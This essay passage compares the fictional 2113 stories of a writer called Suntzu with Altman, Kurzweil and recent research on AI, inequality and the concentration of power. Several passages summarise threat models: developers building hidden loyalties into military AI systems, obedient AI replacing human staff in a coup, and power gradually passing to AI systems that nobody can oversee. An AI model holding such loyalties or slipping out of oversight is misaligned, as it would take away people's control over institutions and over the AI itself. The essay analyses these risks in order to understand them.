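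A lower price doesn't settle this, because it multiplies what everyone can buy by the same factor. In "Three Observations", an earlier essay on the same blog, Altman estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Suppose one person has $100 to spend on AI and another has $1 million. After three years at that rate, the poorer person can buy what $100,000 buys today, and the richer person can buy what $1 billion buys today. Both are far better off, but the richer person still gets 10,000 times as much.

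Altman's essay also contains a partial answer. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in spending adds one step of equal size. A richer person who spends 10,000 times as much as a poorer one would then get only four extra steps, whatever the price. But he also writes that the economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially. Those four steps would therefore become worth more as both people move up the scale, even relative to what the poorer person gets. Together, his observations suggest that falling prices could widen the gap in what people gain from AI.

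This reasoning has limits, because Altman means value to society as a whole, and much of it may go to people other than the buyer. Many people also use the same model at the same price, and extra money mostly buys them more copies of it or more time with it. But a company that can run a million copies has an obvious advantage over a person who can run one.

Land doesn't follow Kurzweil's pattern. Altman expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but he thinks land and luxury goods "may rise even more dramatically". Nobody can make more land in central Amsterdam, and people who spend less on everything else can bid more for it. Suntzu makes the same point in a story from 2022, set two centuries or more in the future. Its narrator has a basic income and modest investments, but can afford less than a day in a third-rate underground town. She says only the "depravedly rich" can afford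 to party in Amsterdam.

Political influence can't become abundant either, because one person can gain a larger share of a decision only by reducing someone else's. Better technology could even make it more unequal. Vinge suggested software to help teams make decisions, but warned that in politics it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Votes are the main protection, since a rich person gets only one. The majority in Suntzu's 2113 depends almost entirely on votes, so it matters a great deal that Chairman One can get what he wants by winning over a bank.

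### Whether the market is enough

Suntzu and Kurzweil therefore disagree more about power than about prices. In PBS's *Will technology help or hinder*, Kurzweil said that incomes would still vary, but that people could download free designs and print clothes and other physical goods at almost no cost. If people can get what they need for almost nothing, it matters much less that others are richer. In Suntzu's stories, cheap goods don't resolve the important conflicts, and the poor get their share of scarce resources only because they outvote the rich and force them to pay.

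Other transhumanists shared her concerns. James Hughes, a sociologist who helped found IEET, argued for a "democratic transhumanism" that would combine human enhancement with social reform. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard recommended Hughes's essay of that name in 2007. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his own writings, Hibbard also calls for "collective, democratic control" of the technology and says he has long considered AI's social and political dangers more serious than its technical ones.

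Altman is closer to Suntzu than his optimism suggests. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, a 2021 essay that proposed taxing companies and land, he wrote, "If public policy doesn't adapt accordingly, most people will end up worse off." A land tax would avoid one of the problems in Suntzu's story, because owners who flee can't take their land with them. In "Three Observations" he adds that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour may need early intervention. So he doesn't expect the market alone to ensure greater equality.

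Suntzu and the optimists still disagree about whether the owners of AI will share willingly. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay American citizens directly. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) describes a version of the plan in which companies would donate the shares to start the fund, and some industry sources expected a stake of 1 to 5 per cent. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require companies to contribute 50 per cent. The OpenAI plan counts against Suntzu's assumption that the rich will try to keep everything, but it lets companies decide how much to give, whereas in her stories the majority sets the rate.

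## Whether AI will concentrate power as she feared

In Suntzu's stories, the majority sets the tax rate even though nine in ten people can't find work. Several works published since 2025 give reasons to doubt that the majority could do so under those conditions. They also examine whether people who are rich when advanced AI arrives will keep their position permanently, and whether a small group could use AI to rule without anyone else's help.

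### Whether votes still count when work doesn't

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, labour has earned about 60 per cent of national output for over a century.

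If AI does most of the work, institutions gradually stop needing human work and consent. Companies stop hiring, and people who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers. The state gets its revenue from AI companies, so it gains little from educating its citizens. Automated police and soldiers don't refuse orders. Nobody has to plan this, because a company or country that keeps people in these roles will tend to fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues call this slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption.

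In The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. States that live on oil or minerals don't depend on their citizens' productivity, and many neglect their citizens, though not all do. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by how much rulers fear a revolt, because that fear gives them a reason to pay for services such as clinics.

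Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear, which leaves democracy as the main protection. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per inhabitant. Their worry about AI therefore applies more to autocracies than to countries where voters can already remove a government.

One reply to Suntzu is that voters in democracies will keep their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people can still elect representatives and regulate AI systems even if those systems control much of the economy. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contains a sceptical answer, that free elections already coexist with huge inequalities of wealth and influence, and with large companies that lawfully avoid tax on much of their profit. These examples are good evidence that voting doesn't make people equal,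 but they don't show that voters would let themselves starve.

Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer, which is that redistribution would replace people's lost income but make them dependent on the state just when it no longer depended on them. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since many live largely on state payments and politicians court them anyway. But the states that pay those pensions still need everyone else's labour, so we can't infer from their case what would happen if nobody's labour mattered.

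Voters may also use their power for something other than redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why workers who would gain from redistribution often vote for right-wing populists instead, and looks for an explanation in what work gives people besides money. In January 2016, Suntzu similarly predicted that populists would win by turning people against outsiders.

Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) offers a model in which governments can compensate workers without harming growth, so falling behind isn't inevitable. The model can't show that governments would want to compensate them. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, therefore urges governments to pass the tax while they still have reasons to look after their citizens.

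So far, politicians are paying attention to voters' worries about AI. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes how candidates of both parties campaigned in that November's American midterms on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. But unemployment was 4 per cent, so these voters could still bargain with their labour. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies approaches the share from oil in those two countries, elections will be a real test of the theory.

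Suntzu anticipated part of this. Her idea that the rich weigh the cost of sharing against the cost of repression is close to Eibl and Hertog's account of oil states, and she suspected that others besides the unemployed would become irrelevant. But she never explained why governments look after ordinary people, so she could not tell when they would stop. In the 2113 series, the majority wins its basic income just as its labour becomes worthless, which is when Kulveit and colleagues would expect the majority's influence to be declining.

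### Whether early wealth fixes everyone's rank

Laine had made a related argument in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a post on his blog, No Set Gauge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person. He starts from the fact that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX and for most of its history gave it much more money than SpaceX had, yet SpaceX is now far ahead. If AI replaces labour, anyone who can afford the computers can run as many copies of the best engineer as they like. Talented people without money then lose their main way to rise, and those who already have money keep a permanent advantage.

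A simple calculation separates two easily confused claims. Suppose that wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, and that households earn no wages and pay any living costs at the end of each year.

| Starting wealth | After 20 years with no spending | After 20 years with costs of $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $67,000 | Nothing; it runs out in the first year |
| $200,000 | $1.35 million | $200,000 |
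| $10 million | $67 million | $66 million |

If neither household spends anything, the richest stays 1,000 times as rich as the poorest, and both end up with almost seven times what they had. Once living costs are included, the poorest is destitute within a year. A basic income of $20,000 would prevent that and leave the ratio at 1,000. So a society could be extremely unequal without abandoning anyone, and evidence of extreme inequality isn't evidence of abandonment. Laine accepts this. He expects that a rich enough world could end material want, and worries instead about a society with a fixed ruling caste in which ambition leads nowhere.

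The ratio might not stay constant. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make inequality compound. Until now, they think, accumulating capital has limited its own effect on inequality, because more machines need more workers, which raises wages and lowers the return on the next machine. Robots that need no workers would end this. Richer people also tend to save more and get access to better investments. If the $10 million in the example earned 12 per cent and the $10,000 still earned 10, the ratio would exceed 1,400 after 20 years.

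Many people would start with no wealth to compound. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that labour is spread far more evenly than wealth, since everyone has one brain and nobody can accumulate more. Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

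Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income could fall far without approaching zero. For it to vanish, machines would have to match people at every task, or the return on capital would have to stay high however much capital there was. Rapid progress makes the second condition less likely because it quickly makes existing AI obsolete. Albrecht argues that as long as workers matter, taxing capital would hurt them by reducing investment and therefore wages. This makes it harder to follow the advice to tax AI early. A government could pass a tax now that takes effect only once labour's share has fallen, but a later government with less need of its citizens could repeal it.

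In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave eight reasons to doubt Laine's conclusion. The most convincing is that voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs may not tolerate immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Without confiscating anything, voters could use taxes to keep fortunes growing more slowly than the economy, so that old wealth gradually loses its importance. A fortune growing by 8 per cent a year in an economy growing by 10 per cent would halve relative to the economy in about 38 years. Laine answers that, historically, only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. Alexander also assumes that votes will still count.

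He also objects that a singularity might overturn property altogether. *On Owning Galaxies* takes the same view and calls it a failure of imagination to expect today's shares to buy moons and galaxies. Overturning property would end the advantage of early wealth, but it wouldn't necessarily help people who had none.

By January 2026, Alexander was more dismissive. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he described rule by oligarchs as part of "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for all. Even then, he wrote, people would be fine, because some of the rich have promised to give away a tenth of their wealth. He was teasing well-off readers in Silicon Valley, but people with no savings would depend entirely on those donors. He also gave no argument for why the range of such outcomes should be so small.

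Suntzu came close to Laine's main concern when she wrote in June 2016 that people need to believe they can get ahead. But her worst case allows more social mobility than his, since hackers, gangsters and anyone who interests the elites can still get rich. She didn't explain how wealth compounds, which matters for her favourite cause, life extension, because death and inheritance break up fortunes. Trammell and Patel warn that inequality could grow without interruption if owners never died.

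She also worried more than Alexander about the rich leaving for space. He imagines rich and poor settling on different worlds and hardly meeting. But her Chairman One moves as far as the asteroid belt and can still cut the basic income of everyone on Earth.

### Whether a few people could rule without help

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later comes to rely on. A small group could keep the strongest AI abilities in weapons design, strategy and hacking to itself.

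Hadshar described a quieter route to concentrated power in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, elections continue, but the parties use AI systems from big technology companies to choose their candidates, who compete over the size of state handouts. People grow richer and are content, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy, investment and what most people get to hear. She added that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

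*A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* warns of a "neo-feudal equilibrium" that revolution couldn't end, because autonomous weapons and AI surveillance need no human cooperation. The term "neo-feudal" isn't Suntzu's own. The warning is about future systems; today's data centres and weapons factories still depend on large numbers of people who could stop working.

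Hadshar thinks the strongest objection to her own view is that almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including some of the current elite and people at AI companies that aren't in the lead, so they all have reason to resist. Rival states can also check concentrated power, as when other powers conquered Nazi Germany and when the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that were run differently. She answers that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed, and that people may not notice in time what is happening. She also fears that the last few powers could use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves.

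Rivalry prevents rule by one person more reliably than it preserves people's share of power. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society in which families or groups build up power, such as connections, money for lobbying or weapons, to win conflicts over resources. In a small society, evenly matched rivals can keep one another in check. Beyond a certain population, equality becomes unstable, and only dictatorship or a sufficiently narrow oligarchy can last. The model isn't about AI and leaves out deliberate limits on competition, so it is mainly a reason not to expect rivalry alone to prevent power from concentrating.

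The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Very few organisations can match that, and the leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they sell. But there are several leading companies rather than one, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best public ones, so it is hard to keep an ability exclusive for long. Downloading a model doesn't provide the computers needed to run a million copies of it, however, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this check depends on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

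Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the midterms, while those that favoured safety rules did well. This makes Hadshar's quieter route look less likely for now, though new federal laws would still need the president's signature.

Many of the proposed safeguards shift power from one group to another instead of spreading it. Hadshar points out that government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but makes abuse by a government easier. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends giving many parties access to powerful AI, but notes that wide access has its own dangers.

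Suntzu foresaw the tools of such a regime, from armed drones to mass surveillance, but not how they might free rulers from depending on other people. In June 2016, she still thought that a desperate population would overwhelm any security force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to remove that limit on rulers' power. In Suntzu's 2113 series, repression starts to fail when whistle-blowers expose government crimes, but a police force of obedient machines might have no whistle-blowers. She also tends to treat the elites as a single group with a common interest, which largely overlooks the possibility that rival companies and states could block one another.

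In Suntzu's scenario, the elites also stay in charge of their machines. Kulveit and colleagues think they might not, because AI systems would do so much work, so quickly, that nobody could properly oversee it. Power could then pass to the systems without a revolt or anyone deciding to hand it over. The owners would lose control along with everyone else, and their compounds and drones would not protect them, because the same systems would run those too. Suntzu came closest to this idea in January 2016, when she remarked that whoever is left may become irrelevant too.
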